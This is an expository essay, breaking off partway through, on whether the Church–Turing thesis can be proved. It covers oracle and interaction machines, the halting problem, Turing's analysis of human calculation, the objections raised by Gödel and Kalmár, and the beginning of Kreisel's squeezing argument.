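# Whether it can be proved that no model of computation is more powerful than the Turing machine

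## What the question asks

The Turing machine is a mathematical model of step-by-step calculation. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1936, before electronic computers existed, to define exactly what a person can work out by following rules. A model of computation is a precise description of a device or procedure that fixes which outputs go with which inputs. Other models include the lambda calculus of the American logician Alonzo Church, the recursive functions, and every ordinary programming language. All of these compute the same functions as the Turing machine, which is one reason most logicians accept the Church–Turing thesis. The thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute every function that a person could calculate by rule.

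Researchers still disagree about whether anyone can prove the Church-Turing thesis, or the stronger claim that nothing at all is more powerful than the Turing machine. They disagree partly about words, because "more powerful", "model of computation" and "undecidable" each have several meanings, and the answer depends on which meaning is used.

### One machine, step by step

A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. The tape is unlimited, but any run that halts uses only a finite part of it. Each instruction applies to one combination of state and scanned symbol, and specifies the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. When no instruction applies, the machine halts, and whatever is on the tape is its output.

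*Hypercomputation*, Ord's survey of machines that would exceed Turing's, starts with a machine that tests whether a number is even. The version below needs only two working states. The number n appears on the tape as a row of n strokes. The machine starts in state E, which means "an even number of strokes so far", with its head on the leftmost stroke.

| State | Symbol scanned | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
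|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | stroke | blank | right | O |
| O | stroke | blank | right | E |
| E | blank | stroke | right | stop |
| O | blank | blank | right | stop |

If the input is the number three, the machine starts in state E on the first of three strokes, erases it, moves right and enters state O. It erases the second stroke and returns to E, then erases the third and enters O again. The head is now on a blank square, so the last line of the table applies and the machine stops with an empty tape, which stands for 0. If the input is two strokes, the machine reaches the blank square in state E and writes a single stroke, which stands for 1. The machine computes the function whose value is 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones. A function on the natural numbers is computable (an older word is "recursive") if some Turing machine produces its values in this way.

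Not every machine stops. Suppose we changed the third line of the table so that the machine left the square blank, moved right and stayed in E. The altered machine would still stop on every odd number, but on an even number it would move along the blank tape forever.

The thesis relates Turing machines to the informal idea of an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for such a method: it consists of finitely many exact instructions; it yields the result in finitely many steps if nobody makes a mistake; a person could in principle carry it out with only pencil and paper; and the person needs no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an example. Before electronic machines, thousands of people with the job title "computer" did such work for a living, and Turing idealised what they did.

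A person can work through a Turing machine's table by hand, so every Turing-computable function has an effective method. The only difficulty is in proving the converse, that a Turing machine can compute every function that has an effective method.

### The halting problem

Some functions on the whole numbers cannot be computed by any Turing machine. A machine's table is finite, so one can write it as a string of symbols and encode the string as a number. There are therefore no more Turing machines than whole numbers, whereas the functions on the whole numbers are too many to list, even in an infinite list. This means that most functions have no machine that computes them. One such function comes from the halting problem, which is to decide, given the number p of a machine and an input x, whether machine p ever stops when it starts on x.

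Suppose some Turing machine H solves this problem. Then, for any p and x, H stops and prints 1 if machine p stops on x and 0 if it does not.

We can build a machine D from H. Given a number p, D makes a second copy of p and runs H's instructions on the pair (p, p) to determine whether machine p stops when given its own number as input. If the result is 1, meaning that machine p stops, D moves along the tape forever. If the result is 0, D stops.

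D is H with some copying in front and a few extra lines at the end, so D is a Turing machine and has a number, d. When D runs on the input d, it either stops or runs forever. If it stops, then H's result for (d, d) was 0, which is the result for a machine that does not stop, so H was wrong. If it runs forever, H's result was 1, which is the result for a machine that stops, so H was wrong again. Either way H fails on the pair (d, d), so no Turing machine solves the halting problem.

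Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks usually credit with this proof, contains neither the proof nor the halting problem. Turing's machines were meant to run forever, printing the digits of a real number, and he proved that no machine can determine which of them go on printing digits forever. The self-referential argument appears in a 1952 book by the logician Stephen Kleene, and Martin Davis supplied the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think Turing deserves qualified credit, because he also proved that no machine can determine whether a given machine will ever print a given symbol, and that problem converts easily into the halting problem.

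The proof leaves half of the halting problem solvable. A machine can simulate p on x and print 1 if the simulation stops, so it confirms every case in which p halts, but it runs forever without an answer when p does not. The proof also relies on little that is specific to Turing machines. Any family of devices in which one can build D out of H has its own halting problem, which no member of the family can solve.

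### What "more powerful" means

One model of computation is more powerful than another if it computes every function that the other computes and at least one more. Speed and convenience do not count. Extra tapes can make a Turing machine much easier to program, but it still computes the same functions. Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation?*, likewise require that any proposed successor do everything the established models do and also something they cannot, such as deciding a problem that no Turing machine decides. They also require that it be physically buildable, which is a separate question.

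The definition is about functions on the natural numbers, while actual models work on strings, numbers or formulas, so comparing models requires an encoding between these kinds of data. Boker and Dershowitz (2022) note in *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?* that the choice of encoding can affect the result.

By this definition, a more powerful model has existed since 1939, when Turing described the o-machine. This is a Turing machine with an added component, the oracle, that determines whether a number belongs to some fixed set. In Ord's account, the machine marks two squares of its tape and enters a special "call" state. The number of squares between the marks is the query. The machine then enters one state if that number is in the set and another if it is not, but the definition includes no mechanism for how this happens.

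Let the set consist of the numbers that code a machine and an input on which that machine stops. The oracle machine then computes the halting function with a single query. It also computes everything that ordinary Turing machines compute, since it doesn't have to use the oracle. So it is more powerful than the Turing machine, and its definition is exact. In standard mathematics the set of halting pairs is as definite as the set of prime numbers, though there is no rule for telling which pairs belong to it.

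Read literally, the claim that no model of computation is more powerful than the Turing machine is false. Ord also says it is false that Turing machines can simulate every process that one can formalise.

The refutation is easy, though. For any function, there is an oracle machine that computes it, because the oracle can serve as an infinite table of the function's values. There is also no strongest oracle machine. The argument with D also shows that machines with a halting oracle cannot solve the halting problem for machines with that same oracle. A stronger oracle can solve it, but machines with the stronger oracle cannot solve their own halting problem, and so on without end. Turing did not propose oracle machines as a way to calculate. Cockshott and Michaelson quote his remark that an oracle "cannot be a machine".

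### Which models count

Any proof that no model of computation is more powerful than the Turing machine must therefore begin by restricting which models count. The claim is false if the restriction is loose enough to admit a machine with a halting oracle, and trivially true if it admits only models that a Turing machine can simulate.

The claim was historically restricted to what a person can calculate by rule, and in that form it is the Church–Turing thesis proper. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, stress that Turing's main argument for the thesis depends on facts about people. One premise is that a human calculator changes only one symbol in a simple operation. This is plausible for someone with a pencil but false of a parallel machine that prints many symbols at once, so the argument does not extend to machines without further work.

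The question can instead be restricted to what physical devices can do. The physical Church–Turing thesis is that no physically possible device computes a function that Turing machines cannot. Boker and Dershowitz state their version in terms of a person who may use any physical equipment, with finite but unlimited time and materials. That equipment includes pencil and paper, so their physical thesis implies the one about human calculators. The thesis about human calculators does not imply the physical one, because people working by rule might be limited to the computable functions while some quantum or relativistic device was not. Copeland and Shagrir distinguish several physical theses of different strengths and judge that, in the present state of physics, nobody knows whether any of them is true.

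One can also ask whether nature exceeds the Turing machine, without asking about devices. Ord imagines a world that allows arbitrarily fine measurement and contains a rod whose length in binary is a sequence of digits that no Turing machine can produce. Measuring the rod would be a process beyond any Turing machine. But if nobody knows anything else about the length, nobody can use it to answer a mathematical question, so the rod would not give anyone a better computer.

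Computer-science textbooks often prefer to restrict the thesis in a third way, to what any algorithm can do, but the notion of an algorithm keeps growing. Copeland and Shagrir mention parallel, analogue and quantum algorithms, and even algorithms modelled on slime moulds. They also disagree that a Turing machine can carry out every algorithm. In John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, all the cells change simultaneously. A Turing machine changes one square at a time, so it cannot take that step, though it can reach the same grid after many smaller ones. The thesis should therefore compare functions from inputs to outputs, not the processes that produce them. Copeland and Shagrir settle on the formulation that every algorithm has a program in some programming language equivalent to the Turing machine.

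### Doing more without computing more

In a long argument about interactive computing, the comparison shifts from functions to processes. Wegner (1996), in *The Paradigm Shift from Algorithms to Interaction*, observed that a Turing machine receives its whole input before it starts, while an airline reservation system or a robot takes in new input as it runs. He called a Turing machine with added input and output actions an "interaction machine", and claimed that its behaviour cannot be reduced to that of a Turing machine. His formal reason was that no finite tape can hold the input stream, because an adversary outside the machine can always extend it.

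Goldin and Wegner (2002), in *Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation*, argued that interaction solves a problem that no algorithm solves. Their example was a car that has to drive itself home from work. If the car must work out all its steering in advance, its input has to include every pothole and gust of wind, and the future movements of every pedestrian. They thought it absurd to suppose that anyone could compute those movements. A car with a camera can steer by what it sees.

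Cockshott and Michaelson replied that everything an interactive computer receives over its working life could be recorded on a paper tape. If a second, identical computer started with the same program and took all its input from that tape, it would pass through the same states and give the same outputs. They made a similar argument about the persistent Turing machine, a formal model of interaction that keeps its working tape from one task to the next. An ordinary Turing machine with separate tapes for input, work and output can do the same if every jump to its stopping state is replaced with a jump back to its starting state. It then finishes one task, reads more input and carries on with its memory intact. The modified machine does not stop, but it is still a Turing machine.

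Goldin and Wegner anticipated something like the recording. In their example, a videotape of the road would steer the car wrongly, because what the camera sees depends on how the car has just moved. That is true, but the recording is meant to show that the work between input and output is ordinary computation, not to drive the car. Boker and Dershowitz describe a precise way to state this. In each round, an interactive system takes its stored state and a new input, and produces a new state and an output. The same function governs every round, and the question is whether a Turing machine can compute it. For the car it can, even though the camera provides information that the sealed machine lacked.

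Aaronson made the point by parody in *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*. Turing machines cannot toast bread either, so one might announce a stronger model with toasting as a basic operation. But a Turing machine connected to a toaster can run the toaster, and nobody ever supposed that it could make toast without one. The two sides are closer than their tone suggests. Goldin and Wegner grant that Church and Turing had in mind functions on finite strings, and they place interaction outside the thesis, so a claim about interaction cannot be a counterexample to the thesis.

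Interaction can let a Turing machine compute additional functions if the environment supplies them. A Turing machine connected to a source that delivers the values of the halting function one after another will compute the halting function, but the source is then an oracle. Burgin (2007) identified five ways in which interacting systems could gain power beyond the Turing machine, and proved that a system with none of the five performs only recursive computations.

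A system can also gain extra power from the way it is constructed. In *Computational Completeness of Interaction Machines and Turing Machines*, Wegner, Eberbach and Burgin prove that a certain kind of interaction machine can accept any set of words. Their machine is an infinite chain of very simple automata, one for each word in the set. Each automaton accepts its own word and passes every other word to the next. They say that the chain uses no uncomputable information, but choosing its automata requires specifying the whole set, word by word. If a Turing machine could print the list of automata, a Turing machine could also accept the set by waiting for the word's automaton to appear. For the sets that make the theorem interesting, no Turing machine can print that list, and the chain is an infinite lookup table, much like an oracle.

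### Four meanings of "undecidable"

A person who suspects that the question has no provable answer may say that it is undecidable, and could mean any of four things.

One way a statement can be unprovable is by being independent of a formal theory, which means that the theory neither proves nor refutes it. Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, gives the example of the continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite size lies strictly between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. It is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, provided that those axioms are consistent. A statement independent of one theory may be provable in a stronger one. Only a statement in a theory's language can be independent of that theory. The Church–Turing thesis does not meet this condition until someone translates "what a person can calculate by rule" into mathematics, and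 critics can dispute the translation.

An infinite family of yes-or-no questions is algorithmically undecidable if no single Turing machine answers all of them correctly. The halting problem is the standard example. A single question is never undecidable in this sense. One machine can print "yes" on every input and another can print "no", so if the question has an answer, one of the two prints it. We may not know which one, but decidability requires only that a correct machine exist. Poonen draws this conclusion, and *Projected Entangled Pair States* extends the argument to any finite number of questions.

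That 2018 paper, which is mainly about the physics of many-particle systems, uses a counting argument. For n yes-or-no questions there are 2ⁿ possible lists of answers, and each list has a machine that prints it. One of the lists is correct, so one of the machines prints the correct answers.

The Church–Turing thesis and its physical counterpart are each a single statement, so neither can be algorithmically undecidable. The unsolvability of the halting problem does not by itself make either of them unprovable. A family of questions such as "does the model with this description compute more than a Turing machine?" has infinitely many members, so it could be undecidable.

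Poonen explains how the two technical meanings are connected. Suppose that a computer program can list the axioms of a theory, and that everything the theory proves about halting is true. If the theory settled every statement of the form "machine p stops on input x", a Turing machine could solve the halting problem by searching the theory's proofs until it found one that settled the given case. Since no Turing machine can solve the halting problem, the theory must leave some of these statements unsettled. There must be infinitely many of them, because a machine could store the answers to a finite number of exceptions in its table. When ZFC leaves such a statement unsettled, the machine runs forever on that input, because a record of a run that stopped would give a proof that it stops.

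It may also be impossible to settle a statement by experiment. Suppose someone produces a box and says that it solves the halting problem. A test can cover only finitely many inputs, and for any finite list of answers, some ordinary Turing machine gives the same ones. The box's answers alone therefore cannot establish that it computes something no Turing machine can. The physical thesis could still be true or false even if no observer could find out which.

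Finally, a question may lack a definite answer because one of its concepts is vague. Kleene held that the thesis is unprovable because effective calculability is a vague, intuitive notion. The logician Elliott Mendelson called that inference "completely unwarranted", in a passage that Boker and Dershowitz quote. A question about a vague concept can still have a definite answer. "Bald" is vague, yet a person with a hundred thousand hairs is certainly not bald. Similarly, people might never agree on whether some odd procedure counts as an effective method, but that would not affect the thesis if the procedure computed only functions that Turing machines can compute. The question would lack a definite answer only if some borderline method, but no clearly effective one, computed a function that no Turing machine can compute.

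## Turing's argument from what a human calculator can do

The earliest evidence for the Church–Turing thesis was that different definitions of computability turned out to be equivalent. In 1936 Church proposed that the effectively calculable functions are those definable in the lambda calculus, a system for rewriting formulas by repeated substitution. He and Kleene proved that these are also the recursive functions, which logicians define by systems of equations. Turing learned of Church's proposal while preparing *On Computable Numbers* (Turing, 1936), so he added an appendix outlining a proof that his machines and the lambda calculus are equivalent. A machine can carry out the substitutions of the lambda calculus, and a lambda formula can generate the successive stages of a machine's run.

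The American logician Emil Post published a very similar model in the same year. In it, a worker moves along a row of boxes and marks or erases them by following fixed directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists several later models, including Markov's algorithms and the register machine, an idealised computer with a few stores that can each hold a whole number of any size. All of these models compute the same functions.

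No one has found a counterexample, either. Turing showed that his machines can produce the digits of π and e, of every real solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, and of the real zeros of the Bessel functions, which physicists use to describe vibrating drums. According to *Human and Machine Computation* (Szabó, 2017), Kleene observed in 1952 that every effectively calculable function anyone had examined was recursive. He added that the techniques for showing this had become so routine that an exception was hard to imagine.

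The agreement between definitions is good evidence that they are right, but it doesn't prove it. The logician Georg Kreisel asked what rules out a systematic error. If everyone started from the same picture of calculation, all the definitions could leave out the same thing. The equivalence proofs show only that if one definition is right, they all are.

### A definition that was too narrow

Logicians had already made one such mistake in the 1920s, when their best candidate for a definition of "calculable" was primitive recursion. It starts with the constant zero, the function that adds one, and functions that pick out one of their inputs. New functions are built by feeding the output of one function into another, or by giving a function's value at 0 and a rule for getting its value at n + 1 from its value at n. Repeatedly adding one gives addition, repeated addition gives multiplication,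 and repeated multiplication gives powers. In programming terms, the primitive recursive functions are those a program can compute using only loops whose number of rounds is known before each loop begins.

Boker and Dershowitz quote the logician Henk Barendregt, who says that for some time people took these to be all the intuitively computable functions. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann, an assistant of the mathematician David Hilbert, published a function that anyone can calculate and that is not primitive recursive. A later, simpler version has two inputs and three equations:

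- A(0, n) = n + 1
- A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)
- A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))

To find A(1, 1), we use the third equation, which gives A(0, A(1, 0)). The second equation gives A(1, 0) = A(0, 1) = 2, so A(1, 1) = A(0, 2) = 3. Then A(2, 0) = A(1, 1) = 3, and A(2, 1) = A(1, A(2, 0)) = A(1, 3) = 5. The calculation always ends, because every new value we need has either a smaller m or the same m and a smaller n.

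| | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| m = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| m = 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| m = 3 | 5 | 13 | 29 | 61 |
| m = 4 | 13 | 65,533 | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ − 3 | (a far larger number) |

The row for m = 2 grows like doubling, the row for m = 3 like powers of two, and the row for m = 4 like towers of powers. The third entry in that last row has 19,729 digits.

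A grows too fast to be primitive recursive. One can prove that every primitive recursive function f of one input stays below some row of the table, meaning that there is a fixed m with f(n) < A(m, n) for every n. If the diagonal function A(n, n) were primitive recursive, there would be a fixed m with A(n, n) < A(m, n) for every n. Setting n = m would then give A(m, m) < A(m, m), which is impossible.

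Every primitive recursive definition yields a value for every input, and one can list the definitions. A person can therefore calculate a function that is not on the list by taking the value of the nth function at n and adding one. The same method fails for Turing machines because the calculation never finishes if the nth machine runs forever on input n. Removing those machines from the list would require solving a form of the halting problem, and anyone who could do that by following a rule would already have refuted the thesis. Robin Gandy, Turing's only doctoral student, counted this failure as evidence for the thesis. He also thought that it left the matter open, since some genius might one day invent an entirely new sort of calculation.

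The Ackermann case at least shows what a refutation would look like. McLarty (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, describes it as a function that is provably not recursive and a procedure that every competent judge agrees will always yield the function's values in finite time. McLarty does not expect anyone to produce one.

### The limits on a calculator

Kurt Gödel, the leading logician of the period, was not persuaded by the early definitions of effective calculability. He told Church that identifying it with the lambda calculus was "thoroughly unsatisfactory", and he doubted that his own equations for recursive functions covered every possible recursion. Turing's paper changed his mind because it argued from what a person does when working out a number on paper, rather than from the rules of a particular formal system. Turing calls this person "the computer".

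The person writes symbols on paper ruled into squares, like a child's arithmetic book. Turing thought that the paper's two dimensions were never essential, so he replaced it with a tape. He also assumed that the person uses only finitely many kinds of symbol, because among infinitely many, some would differ too little to tell apart. In a footnote, he treats a symbol as a patch of ink in a unit square, and measures the distance between two symbols by how much ink must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. Any infinite collection of symbols must then contain pairs that are arbitrarily close together. The restriction matters little, since a person can always write a string of symbols in place of a single new one.

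A person can also take in only a limited number of squares at a glance, at most B. Turing gives the example of comparing 9999999999999999 with 999999999999999. Nobody can tell at a glance whether they are the same number, so one has to compare them digit by digit. Turing counts this as several steps because it takes several observations.

The person can also shift attention only a limited distance, so each newly observed square must lie within a fixed number of squares, L, of one already being observed. One might object that people can jump straight to a distant place if it carries a label, as when a proof cites an earlier theorem by number. Turing replies that people can recognize labels at a glance only when they are short. In a paper long enough to contain Theorem 157767733443477, the reader would have to compare the numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking them off in pencil. Finding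 a long label is therefore a small calculation that a machine can also do.

The person's next step depends only on the observed symbols and on what Turing calls the person's "state of mind". He assumes that only finitely many states of mind matter because, as with symbols, if there were infinitely many, some would be so similar that the person would confuse them. Finally, he breaks the work into operations so simple that it is hard to imagine dividing them further. In each operation, the person either changes one observed symbol or switches from observing one square to observing another within range, and may also enter a new state of mind.

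### From the calculator to a Turing machine

Turing can now describe a machine that does the person's work. It has one internal state for each state of mind, scans B squares at once, and has the same limit L on its moves. An ordinary Turing machine scans only one square and moves one square at a time. Turing says only that the two kinds of machine do not differ very essentially, and leaves the conversion to the reader.

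As an example of the conversion, suppose a person has to determine whether a row of strokes has an even or odd number of them, and can see two neighbouring squares at once. For simplicity, both observed squares move together. If both squares hold strokes, the person shifts two squares to the right and looks again. If only the left square holds a stroke, the number is odd. If both are blank, it is even.

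An ordinary machine starts on the leftmost square in state P. It can read only one square at a time, but its state can record the left symbol while it reads the right one. State P₁ means that the left square held a stroke, and P₀ means that it was blank.

| State | Symbol scanned | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | stroke | stroke | right | P₁ |
| P | blank | blank | right | P₀ |
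| P₁ | stroke | stroke | right | P |
| P₁ | blank | blank | right | stop (odd) |
| P₀ | blank | blank | right | stop (even) |

Given three strokes, the person looks at squares 1 and 2, sees two strokes, shifts to squares 3 and 4, sees a stroke and a blank, and stops with the result "odd". The machine reaches the same result in four steps instead of two. It reads the first stroke and enters P₁, reads the second and returns to P, reads the third and enters P₁ again, then reads the blank and stops.

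The same method works for any B and L. With ten digits and a blank, a person who sees five squares at once can see at most 11⁵ = 161,051 different views, so the machine needs only finitely many extra states to record them. Turing's rules also allow the observed squares to end up far apart. The ordinary machine can then keep a special mark on each one and move back and forth between the marks. It may be very slow, but it will reach the same result.

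### The theorem and its premise

The argument combines a mathematical theorem with a premise that is not mathematical. The theorem is that a Turing machine can do any calculation that respects these limits, and the premise is that every calculation by rule respects them. Together they imply the thesis. Szabó credits Wilfried Sieg, who later turned the limits into formal axioms, with isolating the theorem and stating it exactly. Its conditions are that the person's present view determines the next step, that the person can recognise only a bounded amount at once, and that the person changes only what is in view. A critic who accepts the theorem can still reject the thesis by finding a rule-governed calculation that breaks one of these conditions.

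The theorem holds for any values of B and L, as long as they are finite. It would apply even to a creature with far sharper eyes and a far better memory than ours. The limits must be finite because a calculator with a separate state of mind for every whole number could have memorized the entire halting function, and would need no method to work it out.

The states of mind may still seem a mysterious ingredient, and Turing offered a version of the argument without them. Suppose that the person does one step at a sitting and then goes away and forgets everything. Before leaving, the person must write a note saying how to go on, and that note must be enough to carry out the next step and write the next note. The tape and the note together then fix the whole state of the calculation, and both are just strings of symbols. If a rule expressible in formal logic relates each such string to the next,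 a machine can produce the strings one after another. (Turing also gave an argument that starts from formal logic itself and treats the digits of a number as theorems.)

#### Paper and notation

Turing's remark that two-dimensional paper is inessential is the most hurried step in the argument. Gandy complained that Turing argued this "much too briefly", since it isn't obvious that a calculation on a sheet stays local when someone copies it onto a tape. If we write the rows of a sheet 100 squares wide one after another on a tape, the square just below the one in view ends up 100 squares away. This distance grows with the width of the sheet, so there is no fixed limit on how far along the tape one step on the sheet can reach.

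A machine with a one-dimensional tape can still imitate a calculation on squared paper. It marks the end of each row, counts squares to find the one it needs, and shifts the later rows along when a row needs more room. A single step on paper takes many steps on the tape, but the machine computes the same function. The same method works in three dimensions. Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich have raised a more general doubt that is harder to remove. They ask how we can be certain that strings can encode every elaborate structure a calculation might use, and that effective operations on strings can imitate every operation on those structures. Copying sheets of paper onto tape does not answer this, because the question concerns structures that nobody has yet described.

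A related difficulty affects the step from symbols to numbers. Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts the thesis but denies that Turing's work analyses what it is to compute a function on numbers. Turing machines act on symbols, so one must first say which symbols stand for which numbers, and Rescorla argues that this makes the analysis circular. Suppose we write n as n strokes and add a star if machine number n stops when given its own number. A machine that only looks for the star would then "compute" part of the halting function. We want to exclude this notation because nobody could work out by rule where the stars go, but "by rule" is the idea we were trying to analyse. Plain rows of strokes don't raise this problem, so the thesis survives. The objection is to the claim that the analysis rests only on facts about symbols.

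#### Gödel's growing mind

Gödel at first thought Turing's analysis correct beyond any doubt. In a note from about 1972, however, he objected that Turing had ignored how the mind develops as it is used. A person may have only finitely many distinguishable states of mind at any given stage, but Gödel thought that their number might grow towards infinity as the procedure goes on.

Boker and Dershowitz give Kleene's reply that an algorithm is something one mathematician can describe completely to another before they apply it. Kleene asked how anyone could explain to him, in an interview of finite length, a procedure that depends on states of mind he won't have until long after the interview.

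I think one can put the reply more sharply by asking how the new states arise.

If new states of mind arise by a rule, the person could write that rule in the note of instructions, and a Turing machine could follow it however large the notes became. Gödel's objection therefore applies only to a mind that grows in a way no finite rule describes. Such minds may exist, but the thesis concerns only people who follow instructions fixed in advance, and a person who relies on that kind of growth is no longer doing so. Israel (2002), in *Reflections on Godel's and Gandy's Reflections on Turing's Thesis*, reads Gödel as raising the possibility of computation procedures that do not reduce to Turing's basic steps. On Kleene's view, these procedures would not be algorithms.

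#### Kalmár and the uniform method

Turing had noticed something close to this. He considered the sequence whose nth digit records whether the nth machine prints digits forever. No machine can produce the whole sequence. As far as he knew, people might still be able to calculate as many of its digits as they liked, "but not by a uniform process". After a certain number of digits, they would need an essentially new method to calculate more.

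In 1959 the Hungarian logician László Kalmár based an objection to Church's thesis on this possibility. Szabó (2017), in *Kalmár's Argument Against the Plausibility of Church's Thesis*, counts Kalmár's paper among the few ever written against the thesis. According to *The Debate about Church's Thesis and its Converse* (2010), the objection relies mainly on "proof by any correct means", which Kalmár used to describe a "method" for computing a function that is not recursive.

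Applied to the halting problem, the method is to simulate a given machine on a given input step by step while looking for a proof, by any correct means, that it never stops. If the machine stops, the simulation will show it. If it runs forever and a correct proof of this exists, the search may find that proof. If every case ended in one of these ways, people could calculate the halting function. Kalmár therefore reasoned that if the thesis is true, some machine must run forever although no correct means will ever prove that it does, which he found implausible.

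The weak point is the instruction to use any correct means. If someone fixes the permitted means as a list of axioms and rules, a Turing machine can search through the proofs, and we know that it will miss some cases. If nobody fixes them, the instruction does not specify the calculator's next step, so following it takes ingenuity. Kalmár did not accept that calculability requires one method fixed for all time. In a passage that Boker and Dershowitz quote, he says that what counts as effectively calculable, or as provable, must keep changing as mathematics develops.

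But we can't drop the demand for a uniform method altogether. For any single input, some machine prints the right value, even if we don't know which one. If each input could have its own method, every function would count as calculable, including those that no one could ever work out. Kalmár needs a middle position, in which the methods keep changing but still form one procedure, and it is hard to say what would make them one procedure. His objection is better evidence about how mathematicians discover proofs than about what a clerk can do with a list of instructions.

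### Can a proof be about an informal notion?

Even someone who finds Turing's premise obviously true may hesitate to call the argument a proof. Kleene thought no proof was possible, because effective calculability is a vague notion. Kalmár agreed, despite his doubts about the thesis. On the opening page of his paper, reproduced in Ádám and Dömösi's *Kalmár László* (1986), he says he will not disprove the thesis, since mathematicians have defined only one of the two notions it equates.

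One could avoid the problem by making the thesis a definition, as Church had done. Post objected that this would disguise a hypothesis that needs continual checking. Kalmár pointed out that someone might later produce a function that is not "effectively calculable" by the definition, although everyone can see how to calculate its values. Roughly this happened with primitive recursion, which turned out to exclude some functions that are clearly calculable.

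Mendelson rejected Kleene's inference from vagueness and pointed out that half of the thesis already has a proof. The basic recursive functions are plainly calculable by rule. If one can calculate some functions, one can also calculate whatever comes from them by substitution, by recursion, or by searching for the least number with a given property, provided that there is one. Every recursive function is therefore effectively calculable. Mendelson said that this was as clear a proof as any he had seen in mathematics, although it uses the informal notion of calculability throughout. A similar argument uses Ackermann's function to show that some calculable functions are not primitive recursive, and textbooks present that as a proven result.

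These examples show that vagueness alone does not prevent proof, but they do not show that the other half of the thesis is provable. The easy half only requires checking that a person could carry out procedures already specified, while the hard half covers every procedure that anyone could ever devise.

Gandy thought that Turing had met this demand. Gandy stated as a theorem that whatever a human being can calculate by a fixed routine is computable, and he considered the proof as rigorous as many that mathematicians accept. Szabó objects that no one has proved Gandy's version, which leaves "fixed routine" unanalysed. The proven theorem is about calculators who satisfy precise conditions. Szabó also says that nobody but Gandy regards Turing's analysis as a proof, but Boker and Dershowitz report that Mendelson and the philosopher Stewart Shapiro do.

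Much of the remaining disagreement is over the word "proof". Shapiro uses it for a rationally compelling argument that should thoroughly convince a mathematician. He grants that if someone translated Turing's argument into set theory, no formal derivation could settle whether the translation was faithful. The philosopher Janet Folina replies that mathematicians normally call something a proof only if they believe that it could be formalised in principle. She adds that the thesis can belong to mathematics without being provable. Szabó sides with Folina, and suspects that her opponents have no reason to widen the notion of proof except to include the argument for the thesis. That seems unfair, since the result about Ackermann's function gives them an independent reason.

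In *Remarks on Church's Thesis* (2016), the logician Harvey Friedman takes a more practical view and treats the thesis as a request for a striking theorem, one showing that any notion of computation satisfying some unexpectedly weak conditions stays within the recursive functions. People can then propose "proofs", compare their conditions, and criticise them. On this view, Turing's argument is an early attempt that later ones can improve on.

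Turing did not claim to have proved the thesis. In 1936 he wrote that all arguments for it must be appeals to intuition, and are therefore "rather unsatisfactory mathematically". In notes quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia, he compared the phrase "systematic method" to the word "vegetable", which everyone understands well enough until they have to classify rhubarb or tomatoes. Mathematics requires more than this ordinary understanding, because one must be able to say whether any proposed method is allowed.

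In 1954 Turing discussed the closely related claim that every systematic method corresponds to a puzzle about substituting symbols. He said that one does not attempt to prove such a statement, and that its status is "something between a theorem and a definition". The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that, for the thesis, the theorem is that whatever can be calculated within Turing's limits is computable, and the definition is Church's proposal to identify the calculable functions with the recursive ones. Proving the thesis itself would also require establishing with mathematical certainty that Turing's account of human calculation is correct, which nobody has yet done.

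## Arguments from the completeness of first-order logic

Turing's argument rests on what human calculators can see, remember and tell apart. Other logicians have argued for the thesis from the way a calculation's result follows from its instructions. Someone who works out 2 + 2 from the rules of addition is drawing a conclusion from premises, and logic has an exact theory of which conclusions follow from which premises.

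### The completeness theorem

First-order logic is the standard formal logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", where "all" and "some" range over individual objects, such as numbers, but not over sets of them. A formal proof in this logic is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either a premise or follows from earlier sentences by one of a few fixed rules, such as inferring B from A and "if A then B". The rules depend only on the form of the sentences, so a Turing machine can check whether a list is a proof.

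The sentences get their meaning from a structure, which is a collection of objects with an interpretation of each non-logical symbol. A conclusion follows from premises if it is true in every structure where all the premises are true. For example, the premise that for every x there is a y greater than x does not imply that some single y is greater than every x, because among the whole numbers the premise is true and the conclusion is false. The reverse inference is valid, because if some y is greater than every x, then every x has something greater than it, whatever the objects are and whatever "greater" means.

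It is easy to check that the rules never lead from truth to falsehood, so whatever has a proof follows from its premises. In 1929 Gödel proved the converse, which is the completeness theorem: whenever a conclusion follows from some premises, it has a formal proof from them. This is surprising, because "follows" involves infinitely many structures, many of them infinitely large, while a proof is a finite list that uses only the fixed rules. Hilbert and Ackermann had still treated the question as open in their textbook of 1928, according to Kahle (2019), in *Is There a "Hilbert Thesis"?*

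The completeness theorem is compatible with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which is about theories of arithmetic. If a theory neither proves nor refutes a sentence, that sentence is true in some of the structures that satisfy the axioms and false in others. It therefore does not follow from the axioms, so the completeness theorem does not imply that it has a proof.

### Kreisel's squeezing argument

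In 1967 Kreisel used the completeness theorem to prove a result about the informal notion of validity in virtue of form. An argument is valid in this sense if no reinterpretation of its non-logical words, over any objects whatever, makes the premises true and the conclusion false. The definition just given considers only structures built out of sets. Since there is no set of all sets, that definition leaves open the possibility that an argument holds in every such structure but fails when "all" ranges over every set.

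Kreisel showed that formal provability, informal validity and truth in every set-theoretic structure pick out the same first-order arguments. If an argument has a formal proof, it is informally valid, because the rules evidently preserve truth however large the collection of objects is. If it is informally valid, it holds in every set-theoretic structure, because those structures are among the possible interpretations. If it holds in every set-theoretic structure, it has a formal proof by completeness.

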